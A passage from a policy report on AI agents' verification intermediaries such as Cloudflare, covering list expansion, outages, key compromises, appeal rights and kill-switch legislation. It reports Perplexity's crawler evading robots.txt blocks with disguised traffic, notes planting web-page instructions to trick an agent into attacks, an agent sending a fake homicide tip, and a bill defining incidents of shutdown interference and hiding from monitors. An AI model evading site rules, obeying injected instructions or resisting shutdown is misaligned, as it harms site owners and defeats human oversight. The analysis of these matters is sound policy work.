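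The IWF's list was secret and kept its purpose, so secrecy alone did not cause expansion. Secrecy probably does make expansion harder to notice and reverse. A vague category lets a list's owner widen it without openly adopting a new purpose, as GIFCT did with mass violence. A clear legal definition can prevent this, but it didn't stop the courts from reusing the British filter. Reuse was easy in all four cases, which helped lists expand but can't explain why only some did. Four well-known cases are too few to establish a rule, and lists that kept to their purpose get less attention.

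### What counts as a misbehaving agent?

"Misbehaving agent" could become an even vaguer category than terrorism. Hardly anyone would defend an agent that guesses passwords. But an agent that collects articles without paying may be breaking copyright law, a site's terms or no law at all, depending on the country and what it does with the text, and one that compares prices may simply be unwelcome to the sites it visits.

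Cloudflare's policy already covers more than attacks, because an agent can lose verified status for ignoring a site's robots.txt file. A retailer that dislikes price comparison could use this file to put its product pages off limits. Agents would then have to leave the retailer out of their comparisons or risk losing verified status, and with it access to other shops that want to be compared.

Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in how it defines misconduct. Since 2025 it has offered websites a way to charge AI crawlers for access, a service that becomes more valuable if crawlers that don't pay lose their verified status. However, site owners may want protection from scraping as much as from attacks, and Cloudflare never promised to remove agents only for safety reasons. The problem arises if websites adopt its list for its safety benefits and Cloudflare then increasingly uses it to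 enforce commercial preferences.

Cloudflare plans to tighten verified status by requiring operators to show that they can hold their users to account. The risk of function creep depends largely on what users would be accountable for. The requirement would stay fairly narrow if it covered only attacks and fraud. But if websites could report anything they considered abuse, a retailer might report customers for comparing prices, and the operator would have to discipline them or risk losing its verified status.

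Secrecy is less of a problem for Cloudflare than for GIFCT or the IWF, because its directory is public and anyone can see when an agent disappears from it. Cloudflare also now tells applicants why it rejected them, but other people can't see those reasons and so can't easily tell whether the grounds are changing. Cloudflare would judge the operators' evidence itself, with little outside checking.

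Reusing a list of verified agents for another purpose would be even easier than reusing the British filter, where someone had to go to court to add a site. When Cloudflare gave itself the power to revoke verified status for everything an organisation runs, that power applied to the websites that follow its list without their having to change anything.

Labels like GIFCT's could limit this. They show members whether an entry was listed for a threat, a recruitment video or footage of a particular attack, so members can treat each differently. Cloudflare could tell websites whether an agent lost its status for attacking a site or for ignoring an owner's preferences. A shop that wanted to appear in price comparisons could then block the attackers and still admit the comparison agents.

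## What happens if the verification authority fails or is compromised?

A shared list can do harm even if its owner never changes its purpose. The service behind it might stop responding, a bug might make it give wrong answers, or an attacker might steal the power to approve and remove agents. The best-documented cases come from website security, browser add-ons, email and internet routing, which have relied on central authorities for much longer than AI agents have.

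### Open, closed or out of date

If a shop admits only agents that an intermediary has verified and the intermediary's service goes down, the shop can either fail open, admitting agents without the check until the service returns, or fail closed, refusing them all.

Failing closed harms people who have done nothing wrong. The agents' users can't buy anything, the shop loses their orders, and the operators get complaints about a fault they can't fix. Failing open puts the risk on the shop and its customers, because every agent the intermediary had cut off can get back in. Attackers who know a site fails open also have a reason to overload the verification service first.

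Suppose agents place 50 orders an hour at the shop, each bringing a profit of $4. Failing closed costs $200 an hour. If failing open lets in one fraudulent order an hour at a cost of $80, the shop should fail open. If attackers notice and place three an hour, failing open costs $240 and the shop should fail closed. A bank, where one fraudulent transfer could cost thousands, would normally fail closed from the start.

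The shop could also use its last saved copy of the list, which engineers call failing stale. Approved agents would keep their access, and agents already cut off would stay out. The shop would wrongly admit only agents that the intermediary cuts off during the outage. This avoids most of the harm on both sides for a few hours, unless the saved copy is faulty.

Cloudflare announced in May 2026 that its systems now use the last working configuration where possible, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on what its engineers chose for each case. Its bot detection would fail open. Site owners may therefore never make the choice, though the company said in December 2025 that some services would probably let customers decide.

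### Three outages at Cloudflare

Cloudflare changed its approach after an outage on November 18, 2025, which it called its worst since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025). The company gives each request a bot score, which many site owners use in their rules. The software that calculates the score reads a file of traffic characteristics, which Cloudflare replaces every few minutes to keep up with new bots. That morning, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it over the software's limit of 200 characteristics.

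The file's effect depended on which version of Cloudflare's software a site used. On the newer version, sites returned error pages to all visitors. On the older version, sites stayed up, but every visitor got a bot score of zero. Low scores indicate bots, so sites with a rule to block bots turned away large numbers of genuine visitors.

Most traffic was failing from about 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, and the last problems ended at 17:06. Engineers lost time because they suspected an attack. The database produced a good file on some runs and a bad one on others, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Many customers couldn't log in to change their settings and overrule Cloudflare, because the login page depended on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed.

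On December 5, a kill switch caused another outage. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers used the switch to turn off an internal testing tool that had no effect on customers' traffic. They had used it before, but never on that kind of rule, and this time it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. About 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare serves failed for 25 minutes. TechInformed reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Anthropic's Claude.ai were among the services that went down. A single fault can therefore disrupt both AI companies and the websites their agents visit.

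The closest parallel to a mistaken mass removal came in 2026, when a new Cloudflare clean-up program began deleting the wrong blocks of internet addresses (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). It was supposed to delete only the blocks that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle, but it left one field of its database request empty, and the database returned every customer's blocks. An engineer stopped the program after 50 minutes, by which time it had deleted about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total.

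Websites and applications using those addresses became unreachable. Cloudflare says the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, although its timeline shows just over five hours between the first withdrawal and the last repair. Many customers restored their addresses themselves, but about 300 blocks had also lost their settings and took longest to recover. A program that cleans up a list of verified agents could make the same mistake and remove hundreds of honest operators at once.

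Both 2025 outages came from changes that reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) calls this speed "a feature", and it also makes a central cut-off useful. The company now releases most internal configuration changes in stages and reverses those that cause errors.

Applying the same caution to cut-offs would slow them down. In the earlier example, the cut-off stops 360 of an agent's 600 password guesses an hour, so each extra hour of delay would let 360 more through. That seems worth accepting to catch a mistake that would affect every approved agent. But staged releases only catch errors that show up in traffic measurements, and wrongly refusing one small agent probably wouldn't show up there.

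### Firefox's expired certificate

In May 2019 Firefox disabled its users' add-ons, the small programs that add features such as ad blocking. The browser accepts only add-ons with Mozilla's digital signature, which Mozilla began requiring in 2015 after serious problems with malicious add-ons. According to Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons depended on one certificate. When it expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on May 4, Firefox began to reject them.

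Firefox checked each user's add-ons about once a day, so the add-ons stopped working at different times for different users. Mozilla first sent out a change that suspended the check, to protect users whose add-ons still worked. It then made a new certificate with the same name and cryptographic key as the old one, which made the existing signatures valid again.

To create the certificate, Mozilla needed its most important key, which it kept offline to protect it from theft. An engineer had to drive to the secure location, and it took several attempts to produce the right certificate. The fix started to go out in less than nine hours and took another 6 to 12 hours to reach most users. Some people lost data stored in their add-ons.

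Mozilla knew the certificate would expire and had already generated a replacement, according to Saint-Andre and Miller's *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (2019). But staff had misunderstood whether Firefox enforced the expiry date, partly because they had switched off a similar check after an earlier incident, according to Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019). Mozilla's tests didn't cover expiry either.

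Web Bot Auth reduces this risk because each operator has its own key. If OpenAI let its key expire, websites would reject only OpenAI's signatures. The risk would return if an intermediary used one shared key to sign credentials for all the agents it approves.

### Forged approvals

If an attacker steals a signing key, neither failing open nor failing closed helps, because the service still responds and the forged approvals pass every check. This happened to Microsoft in 2023, according to *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts.

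Attackers linked to the Chinese government obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which show an email service that a user has logged in. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. The key should only have worked for personal accounts, but a separate flaw let it work for business accounts too, which gave the attackers access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. They read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

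The State Department, not Microsoft, first noticed the unusual access, through an alert it had written that used a log Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft, but nine months later it still didn't know how the attackers had got the key.

The 2011 attack on DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates proving websites' identity, shows how hard it can be to clean up after a compromise. *Operation Black Tulip*, a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, dates the attack's start to mid-June and criticises DigiNotar for not reporting it immediately. By the end of July the company thought it had contained the intrusion. But the attackers had issued themselves a certificate for google.com, and somebody used it to intercept the connections of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran, according to the security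 firm Fox-IT. Users' browsers checked that certificate with DigiNotar's own service from August 4 until the company revoked it on August 29, the SANS Internet Storm Center reports.

Investigators identified 531 forged DigiNotar certificates, but some logs were missing, so there could have been more. Browser makers couldn't pick out the bad certificates, so they stopped trusting all DigiNotar certificates, including those of honest customers. De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* recounts that the company went bankrupt.

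If a small verification intermediary were compromised, websites could reject its whole list of approved agents, and the honest operators on it would have to seek approval elsewhere. Rejecting a chokepoint's list would be harder because most approved agents would lose access. Websites might keep trusting the chokepoint's answers for days while it worked out which were false.

### Authorities that can remove a route

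Internet routing has the clearest example of a security scheme that can also cut networks off. Networks tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach, and some have claimed blocks belonging to others, by accident or to intercept traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) guards against this with signed records of which network may announce which addresses. Regional registries, near the top of the scheme, pass blocks to large providers, which pass smaller blocks to their customers. Each of these organizations can issue records only for its own addresses.

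In *On the Risk of Misbehaving RPKI Authorities* (2013), Cooper, Heilman and colleagues studied what could happen if one of these authorities made an error, lost control to an attacker or gave in to a government. An authority that issues a record can also withdraw it. They compare this power to a landlord's power to evict a tenant over a business or political dispute, with no eviction law to protect the tenant.

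The authority can also target a single record. In one example, the American provider Sprint wants to invalidate the record of a network that gets its addresses from one of Sprint's customers. If Sprint revoked the customer's certificate, four other records would fail too, and their owners would complain. Sprint could instead replace the certificate with one that omits 256 of the target's addresses. The target's record would then include addresses outside the certificate and become invalid, while the other four would still work.

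A missing record can have the same effect. If a large block of addresses has a record, routers treat an unrecorded claim to part of it as a hijack, so losing the record for a legitimate route can make that route invalid. National borders give little protection, because the North American registry can invalidate records for networks in Europe and the Middle East.

The damage depends on what each network's routers do with an invalid route:

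| Policy | If an attacker claims someone's addresses | If an authority wrongly invalidates a route |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every invalid route (fail-closed) | The false route is ignored | The addresses become unreachable |
| Use an invalid route when there is no valid one for the same block (closer to fail-open) | The attacker can still divert traffic for part of the block | The addresses usually stay reachable |

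In 2013 the danger was mostly theoretical because few networks had records. By January 2024, enough networks were dropping invalid routes for an attacker to use the scheme against Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator. APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024) reports that the attacker found the password to Orange's account at the European registry, "ripeadmin", in a public leak.

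*Signed but not secure* (Cartwright-Cox, 2024) reports that the account had no second login step. At about 13:50 the attacker signed a record that assigned 2 million addresses to another network. Orange's traffic was badly disrupted by 14:30, and most of its addresses were reachable again by 19:00.

The attacker had stolen one customer's account, and the registry's own systems had worked as designed. An agent's operator could lose access in the same way if somebody broke into its account with an intermediary. Wider adoption had made the routing scheme effective against hijackers, but it had also made the attack on Orange possible. A list of agents would likewise become a more attractive target as its adoption grew.

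### Two authorities instead of one

An authority that is available 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year. Cloudflare's November outage was shorter than that. If 1,000 shops each ran a separate check with the same reliability, on average one check would be down at any moment, and an agent could go to another shop. If all the shops relied on one authority, every check would fail at the same time, for about 8.8 hours a year.

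A second authority would greatly reduce outages. If a shop accepts approval from either of two authorities that are each down 0.1 percent of the time and fail independently, both are down at once for only 0.001 × 0.001 of the year, or about 32 seconds. But a second authority also gives attackers a second target. If each has a 1 percent chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2 percent.

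The harm an attacker could do depends on how the shop combines the two authorities' answers. The table assumes that both authorities have approved lawful agents.

| Shop's rule | Time down per year | Chance an attacker can get a harmful agent in | Chance an attacker can shut a lawful agent out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One authority | 8.8 hours | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two | 32 seconds | About 2% | 0.01% |
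| Both of two | 17.5 hours | 0.01% | About 2% |

Accepting approval from either of two authorities protects lawful agents well, but a harmful agent cut off by one can still get in through the other. Requiring several parties to approve a cut-off also protects lawful agents if a single key is stolen.

The 32-second figure also assumes that the authorities share no cause of failure. If 5 percent of each one's downtime came from a shared cause, both would be down together for about 26 minutes a year, some 50 times longer. Cloudflare's outages show how this can happen. The newer of its two software versions, written in a different programming language, avoided the bug behind the December outage, but both versions failed in November because they read the same bad file.

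Shared dependencies are often hard to see. Laravel, which hosts web applications, had backups for much of its infrastructure but still lost its connection for about 3 hours and 15 minutes in February because of a mistake by Cloudflare (Laravel, 2026). Krebs on Security's *The Cloudflare Outage May Be a Security Roadmap* (2025) includes advice to check continuously for reliance on a single vendor.

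Two lists of agents might run on the same cloud provider or use the same code library to check signatures. Visa's and Mastercard's lists, for example, could both depend on Cloudflare to do the checking. A small operator may also apply only to the largest intermediary, leaving its agent with no second approval to fall back on.

### Using a stolen cut-off

An attacker who controlled a chokepoint could remove a rival's shopping agent just before Christmas. Its users would see it fail at one shop after another, and many would switch. The attacker could also restore the agent after a few hours and remove it again the next week, making the service look unreliable.

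Without stealing anything, a competitor could plant instructions on web pages that a rival's agent reads and trick the agent into attacking other sites. The intermediary would then follow its normal procedure and remove the agent, and perhaps everything else the rival runs.

A hostile government could try to remove every agent run by companies in another country. People there could still use websites themselves, but businesses that relied on agents to order supplies or book freight could lose days of work. The government could also compel an intermediary within its own borders to remove the agents, without breaking into anything.

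After the February outage, Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker that would stop address withdrawals when they happened too fast or too broadly. A similar limit on removing agents might stop an attack on a whole country's operators, but not the removal of one competitor. Cooper and colleagues' example from Sprint shows the same problem, because a precise removal causes too little damage elsewhere to attract attention.

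Anyone could monitor Cloudflare's public directory of agents for such removals. In *From the Consent of the Routed*, Heilman, Cooper and colleagues (2014) similarly built tools that detect changes to routing records that could take addresses offline. But an attacker inside the network might leave an agent in the directory and make Cloudflare's systems tell websites that it was unverified. To catch that, the agent's operator would have to keep testing it on sites behind Cloudflare.

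## What notice and appeal should a blocked agent's operator get?

An operator whose agent stops getting into websites needs to know whether someone removed it on purpose, why, and how to appeal. Intermediaries mostly decide for themselves how much of this information to provide.

### What Cloudflare and DataDome offer

Under its October 2026 policy, Cloudflare removes a verified service that breaches any of the requirements. The policy sets no notice period for removals, doesn't require Cloudflare to give reasons and describes no appeal process.

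Cloudflare gives applicants more help. In *BotBase for Operators*, its August 2026 announcement of new tools, Laxman admitted that operators had found the application process a "black box". Laxman said they could now track and correct an application in the dashboard, which also gives steps for fixing a rejected one.

Software now does most of the reviewing, because applications have grown about sevenfold since 2023. It looks for duplicate entries, checks that the bot's name is specific enough and tests its proof of identity, then passes doubtful cases to staff. Mistakes at this stage are fairly easy to correct, because a signature either verifies or doesn't, but a removal for misconduct depends on evidence the operator may never have seen.

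Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* calls removal "a deterrent with teeth" because more than 20 percent of web domains sit behind Cloudflare. Removal may also become more public. Cloudflare's old directory listed only well-behaved bots, but its replacement, BotBase, can also track badly behaved ones, according to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*.

In October 2026 Cloudflare announced a milder penalty. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*, reports that verified bots will drop to a lower trust band if they ignore robots.txt or a website's automatic request to slow down. Each customer will choose the lowest band it accepts. Cloudflare has not set a start date. An operator that could see its score falling would have time to fix the problem. But an agent could also lose access to many sites without Cloudflare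 formally removing it.

The security vendor DataDome uses "verified" differently, to mean that it can identify a crawler with high confidence. As of May 2026, DataDome's *What is PerplexityBot?* labelled the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity "Verified" but also recorded that it did not respect robots.txt. DataDome's customers authorised it 0 percent of the time. Because DataDome records identity and conduct separately, an operator accused of misconduct doesn't lose its proof of identity. But the entry gives Perplexity no way to dispute the robots.txt label.

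### The removal of Perplexity

Cloudflare had verified Perplexity's crawler until August 2025. Perplexity answers questions partly by fetching web pages, and it had two bots that identified themselves, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed both bots in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules, but complained that Perplexity was still getting their content.

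*Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes how Cloudflare tested the complaint. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, told all bots to keep out and blocked Perplexity's two declared bots. When asked about the sites, Perplexity still described their content in detail.

Cloudflare found that after a site blocked Perplexity's declared bot, requests arrived from a visitor posing as the Chrome browser on a Mac. The visitor kept switching networks and used IP addresses that weren't on Perplexity's published list, changing those too. Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to recognise the same visitor on tens of thousands of domains. It counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. In the same test, ChatGPT's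 bot stopped when robots.txt disallowed it and when it met a block page.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the verified list and added the hidden crawler to a rule that even customers on its free plan can use to block AI crawlers. It published the decision and the evidence together. In the announcement, Cloudflare mentioned no earlier warning to Perplexity and no way for the company to regain its status.

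Perplexity said Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from Browserbase, a remote browser service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*. Perplexity also argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user is not a crawler. It said Cloudflare risked overblocking because Cloudflare couldn't tell helpful assistants from harmful bots, as Montti of Search Engine Journal reports. Search Engine Land's *AI search fight* adds that Perplexity accused Cloudflare of either seeking publicity or being technically incompetent.

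An outside reviewer could have helped with part of this dispute. The test on the new domains is strong evidence that Perplexity obtained pages it had been told not to fetch. The Browserbase explanation doesn't refute it, because Perplexity admits using that service. Cloudflare's traffic estimate is less certain. If Perplexity's figure is right, Cloudflare overstated the hidden traffic at least 65-fold, and a reviewer could probably have settled the question within days using Browserbase's logs. But logs can't show whether an assistant acting for a user should have to obey robots.txt, which is a question about what Cloudflare's policy ought to be.

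Two later documents leave it unclear whether Perplexity has regained verified status. Cloudflare's *Bot reference* still listed both declared bots among the crawlers it tracked in April 2026, and the October policy uses Perplexity-User as an example of an AI assistant.

### What the law requires

No law clearly gives the operator of a removed agent a right to reasons or an appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest, but its main protections apply to companies that store or publish information for their users.

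| Provision | Who must comply | What the affected user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Article 17 | Hosting services, which store users' information | Specific reasons, at the latest when the restriction begins |
| Article 20 | Online platforms, which store users' information and also spread it to the public | A free internal complaint within six months, which software alone may not decide |
| Article 21 | Online platforms | Access to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide but can't bind the platform |

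Articles 20 and 21 generally exempt small companies. The Act treats content delivery networks such as Cloudflare's as caching services, which keep only temporary copies. Article 14 requires these services to explain their restrictions in their terms and apply them proportionately, but the three articles in the table don't cover them.

Telling a website whether to trust an agent isn't hosting either. An operator could argue that its directory entry is information Cloudflare stores and publishes at its request, so deleting the entry triggers all three articles. The argument seems untested. Even if it succeeded, it would cover only the deleted entry, while most of the damage comes from the signal Cloudflare sends to websites. The operator would have a stronger case if Cloudflare also hosted the agent and closed the operator's account.

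The EU's 2019 platform-to-business regulation has stricter deadlines. A marketplace must explain a suspension to the business by the time it begins, and a termination at least 30 days in advance, with exceptions such as repeated breaches. But the regulation covers services that help businesses reach deals with consumers, so it probably doesn't apply to a company that only vouches for agents. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation while keeping its rules on suspensions and complaints until the end of 2032. The European Parliament and the member states would have to approve the repeal.

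In the United States, the constitutional right to due process limits the government, not companies. Operators can still sue under contract or business law. Enigma, a software company, sued its competitor Malwarebytes in 2016 for flagging its programs as potentially unwanted. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the legal immunity for blocking tools doesn't protect a company that blocks a competitor to gain an advantage. In 2023 it ruled that calling the programs "malicious" could be a factual claim that a court can test. A maker of remote browsers might bring a similar case against Cloudflare, which also sells them, but few start-ups could wait seven years for such a ruling.

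Two voluntary standards go further. The Manila Principles, which digital rights groups published in 2015, call for a hearing before content is restricted. In exceptional circumstances the restriction can come first, but a review should follow as soon as practicable. Under the Santa Clara Principles, first published in 2018, a company should tell users which rule they broke and how it detected the violation, and someone who wasn't involved in the first decision should review any appeal. Both standards are about content posted by users, but their procedures would also suit agents.

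### When the cut-off can come first

A hearing before every cut-off would give abusers time to continue, and a hearing months afterwards could come too late to save a lawful operator. The US Supreme Court weighed a similar choice in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), after the government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without a hearing. The Court considered three things:

- the private interest at stake
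- the risk of a mistake, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Eldridge lost because he had been able to answer in writing, the decision to end his benefits depended largely on medical reports, and he would receive back payments if he won a later hearing.

The test doesn't bind Cloudflare, but it helps to separate the cases. An operator has a strong private interest because nobody compensates it for customers it loses during a wrongful block. The risk of a mistake is low when an agent has tried passwords for accounts that never existed, and higher when software has linked a disguised visitor to a company, as in Perplexity's case. Detection systems can also fail. Pingoru's *Issue with Bot Management Traffic Categorization For Verified Bots* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Cloudflare said that it was wrongly identifying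 some verified bots as ordinary automated traffic. Cloudflare found the cause within minutes. A different fault in two of its detection rules had affected some customers since before April 1, 2026, and Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026) shows that the company didn't close the incident until May 18.

The public interest is strongest when harm is continuing. In the earlier password-guessing example, a day's notice would let 8,640 more guesses through. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing after one of his horses tested positive for a drug, but ruled that he was entitled to a prompt hearing afterwards. Operators of blocked agents could be treated the same way, with more notice when waiting does less harm.

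| Breach | Harm while the operator responds | Possible notice |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker controls the operator's servers, or the agent is guessing passwords | High, and continuing | None before the cut-off, reasons within a day |
| The operator has not fixed a known vulnerability | Low until somebody exploits it | A private warning and a few days to fix it |
| The agent's traffic doesn't match its stated purpose | Depends on what it is doing | A warning, unless there are signs of fraud |
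| A crawler ignores a site's request to wait between pages | Slower pages and higher server costs | A warning, then a lower trust band |

Intermediaries might object that explaining a block helps attackers as much as honest operators. This is a strong argument against warning a password thief in advance or publishing exactly how the intermediary detected the attack. It is a weaker argument for telling the operator nothing after the cut-off, because the thief already knows that the requests are failing. Cloudflare published its findings about Perplexity even though it expected the crawler's behaviour to "almost certainly change" as a result.

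An intermediary could tell the operator which rule the agent broke, when, and roughly how many sites it affected, but show its detection methods only to the reviewer. The operator would then have to trust the reviewer to test evidence the operator couldn't see. The 2021 Santa Clara Principles allow exceptions to notice for spam, phishing and malware if the company publishes those exceptions. Without that condition, an intermediary could withhold notice in any inconvenient case by calling it a security matter.

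### 10,000 users and five abusers

Suppose a shopping agent has 10,000 users, and five of them use it to make 600 password guesses an hour. Websites can't tell its users apart. If the intermediary removes the agent from its list, the sites that act on the removal stop 360 of those guesses an hour, but the 9,995 innocent users lose access to those sites.

The intermediary can compare the harm it would prevent with the harm it would cause. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is correct, *H* the hourly harm that a cut-off would prevent if it is correct, and *L* the hourly loss to innocent users. Nearly all of the agent's users are innocent whether or not the accusation is correct, so cutting off the agent before a hearing makes sense only if:

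*p* × *H* > *L*

If one guess in 1,000 succeeds and each stolen account costs $500, *H* is 360 × 0.001 × $500, or $180 an hour. If losing the agent costs each innocent user 50 cents a day, *L* is about $208 an hour, so a full cut-off isn't worthwhile even if the intermediary is certain. If the intermediary blocks the agent only from login pages and this costs users a fifth as much, *L* falls to about $42, and the block is worthwhile at a probability of about 23 percent. These amounts are invented, and *H* would be lower if the abusers moved to other sites, but the example shows why the scope of a cut-off should be part of the decision and of any appeal.

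The intermediary therefore chooses a temporary block on login pages, which would need a more detailed status than Cloudflare's verified label. The case could then go as follows:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The intermediary blocks the agent from login pages for seven days. A public log shows the operator, the rule, the scope and the expiry date |
| Monday, 17:00 | The operator receives the reasons, including the times of the suspicious requests |
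| Tuesday, 15:00 | The operator matches the times to five accounts, closes them and appeals |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The guesses have stopped, so the intermediary lifts the block |
| By the next Monday, 9:00 | An outside reviewer decides whether the block was justified, and the log records the result |

The 9,995 innocent users lose access to login pages for two days, or 19,990 user-days. If the block had lasted the full week, the total would have been 69,965. An open-ended removal that took 30 days to reverse would have cut them off for 299,850 user-days, and from each entire site rather than just its login pages.

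The automatic expiry prevents the intermediary from keeping an operator out simply by not replying. The block ends if the intermediary sends no reasons within a day. It also ends if the reviewer hasn't decided within a week, unless the intermediary has new evidence of abuse. An abuser could wait out the week, but the intermediary could block it again as soon as it made a new attempt. If the operator ignored the complaint, the reviewer could extend the block until the operator responded.

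A week is short for an outside review, but ICANN's Uniform Rapid Suspension system, which handles clear trademark abuse in certain domain names, offers a precedent. Its examiners are normally expected to decide within three business days of starting a case, although the domain's owner first gets 14 days to respond. To finish in a week, the reviewer of a cut-off would have to work mostly from documents and leave complicated disputes, such as Perplexity's argument about robots.txt, for a slower process.

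Reviewing appeals would probably cost a large intermediary a modest amount. If it cut off 40 operators a year and each review took 10 hours at $150 an hour, it would pay $60,000 a year. A start-up running a competing list might struggle to pay that, so strict appeal rules could strengthen the largest intermediaries unless small ones shared a reviewer.

The log also needs limits. Cloudflare's entry for its own remote browser already shows who operates the browser, who can control it and where it publishes its keys. A log of cut-offs could add the dates, rule and outcome of each one without naming users. If the problem is an unfixed vulnerability, the intermediary should leave out the details until the operator has fixed it, because attackers can read the log.

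### Who can appeal

The operator should be able to appeal, since it lost its status and has the records needed to contest the evidence. The users can't realistically bring 9,995 separate cases about the same decision, but they could send the reviewer evidence of the harm. The result of one appeal could apply to all of them.

A user who is personally accused needs a separate appeal. If one of the five closed accounts belongs to somebody whose password was stolen, that person should first ask the operator to reopen it. If the intermediary has also given websites an identifier that follows the person to other agents, the operator can't undo the damage alone, so the user should be able to go to the outside reviewer.

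The developer of the agent's software or model usually has less at stake than the operator. If the intermediary blocks one operator, the developer can supply technical evidence, for example that a bug caused the suspicious requests. The developer should be able to appeal when the intermediary blocks every agent built with the developer's software, because hundreds of small operators may each find an appeal too expensive.

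Some operators have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a researcher investigating a powerful company. Lee and Becker acknowledge that small sources of traffic need privacy and that Cloudflare's system may not extend to people who can't safely be identifiable. An operator that signs its requests could still appeal anonymously. The reviewer would send the operator a random message to sign, and the signature would prove that whoever is appealing controls the agent's key. The log could list the key instead of a name.

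An unsigned agent has no key, but its operator could ask for a one-time code and have the agent send it from the blocked setup. The intermediary could then check whether its systems match the agent to the one they blocked. That would let the operator contest mistaken identity, but an abuser could use the same test to learn which disguises work. The reviewer might have to limit the number of tests or ask for a refundable deposit, and a deposit would again be hardest on the smallest operators.

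## Who should be able to cut off an agent?

Even if an outside reviewer can correct an intermediary's mistakes, it is still an open question whether the intermediary should make the decisions. They could instead fall to a website, the agent's operator, the developer of its model, a government agency, or an independent body with seats for websites, operators and users.

### Six possible holders

If five of the shopping agent's 10,000 users use it to guess passwords, a shop can refuse the agent as soon as it notices, but only on its own site. The intermediary can get the agent refused on the sites that follow its list. The model's developer can close the operator's account, which stops the agent everywhere, including for the 9,995 innocent users. The operator can close only the five users' accounts.

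An honest operator is therefore usually the best party to cut off an agent, if it can. But ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that 79 percent of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by the software company Kiteworks lacked a tested way to stop an active agent in real time. Criminal operators won't stop their own agents.

The operator also normally knows the most about what happened. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a fake homicide tip (FOX 13 Seattle, *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'*, 2026). The police may have had no way to distinguish it from any other tip. An intermediary might have recognised the sender as a bot, but only Anthropic had the records of what the agent had been told to do.

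Anyone with the power to cut off agents has some reason to use it badly. Amazon sells its own shopping assistant and refuses other companies' agents. An operator loses income when it closes a paying customer's account, and a developer may sell an agent that competes with the ones its customers build. Officials can have political motives, as the Icelandic and Backpage payment disputes suggested. An independent body would bring several interests together, but they don't always balance. On GIFCT's board, for example, three large companies hold permanent seats.

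| Holder | Speed | Reach | Knowledge of the facts | Conflict of interest | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | Seconds, once it notices | Its own site | What the agent did there | May want to keep out a rival | Its customers |
| Operator | Minutes, if it has a tested method | The agent or a single user, everywhere | Instructions, accounts and logs | Loses paying users | Its users, and the courts if it causes harm |
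| Model developer | Minutes | Every agent on its hosted model, but no downloaded copies | What goes into and comes out of the model | Loses revenue; may sell a rival agent | Its customers and the courts |
| Verification intermediary | Minutes | Sites that follow its list | Traffic across many sites | Sells agent tools and bot protection | Mainly the websites that pay it |
| Government body | Hours at best, and only after someone reports the problem | Companies within its jurisdiction | Mostly what companies report | Political pressure | Courts, legislators and voters |
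| Independent body | Probably days | Companies that agree to follow it | What the parties submit | Its members' interests | Its members, under its own rules |

The intermediary is fast and has wide reach but is hard to hold accountable, while a government body is accountable but slow and limited in reach. The entries for the independent body are guesses, because no such body yet makes these decisions for agents.

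### What the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The American debate has mostly been about developers and the government. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). It would require some AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

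The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would update these definitions every year, so it could widen the law's coverage without going back to Congress.

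A covered company would need to be able to stop its model from running, end everyone's access, or suspend one account, user or pattern of use. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage
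- a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
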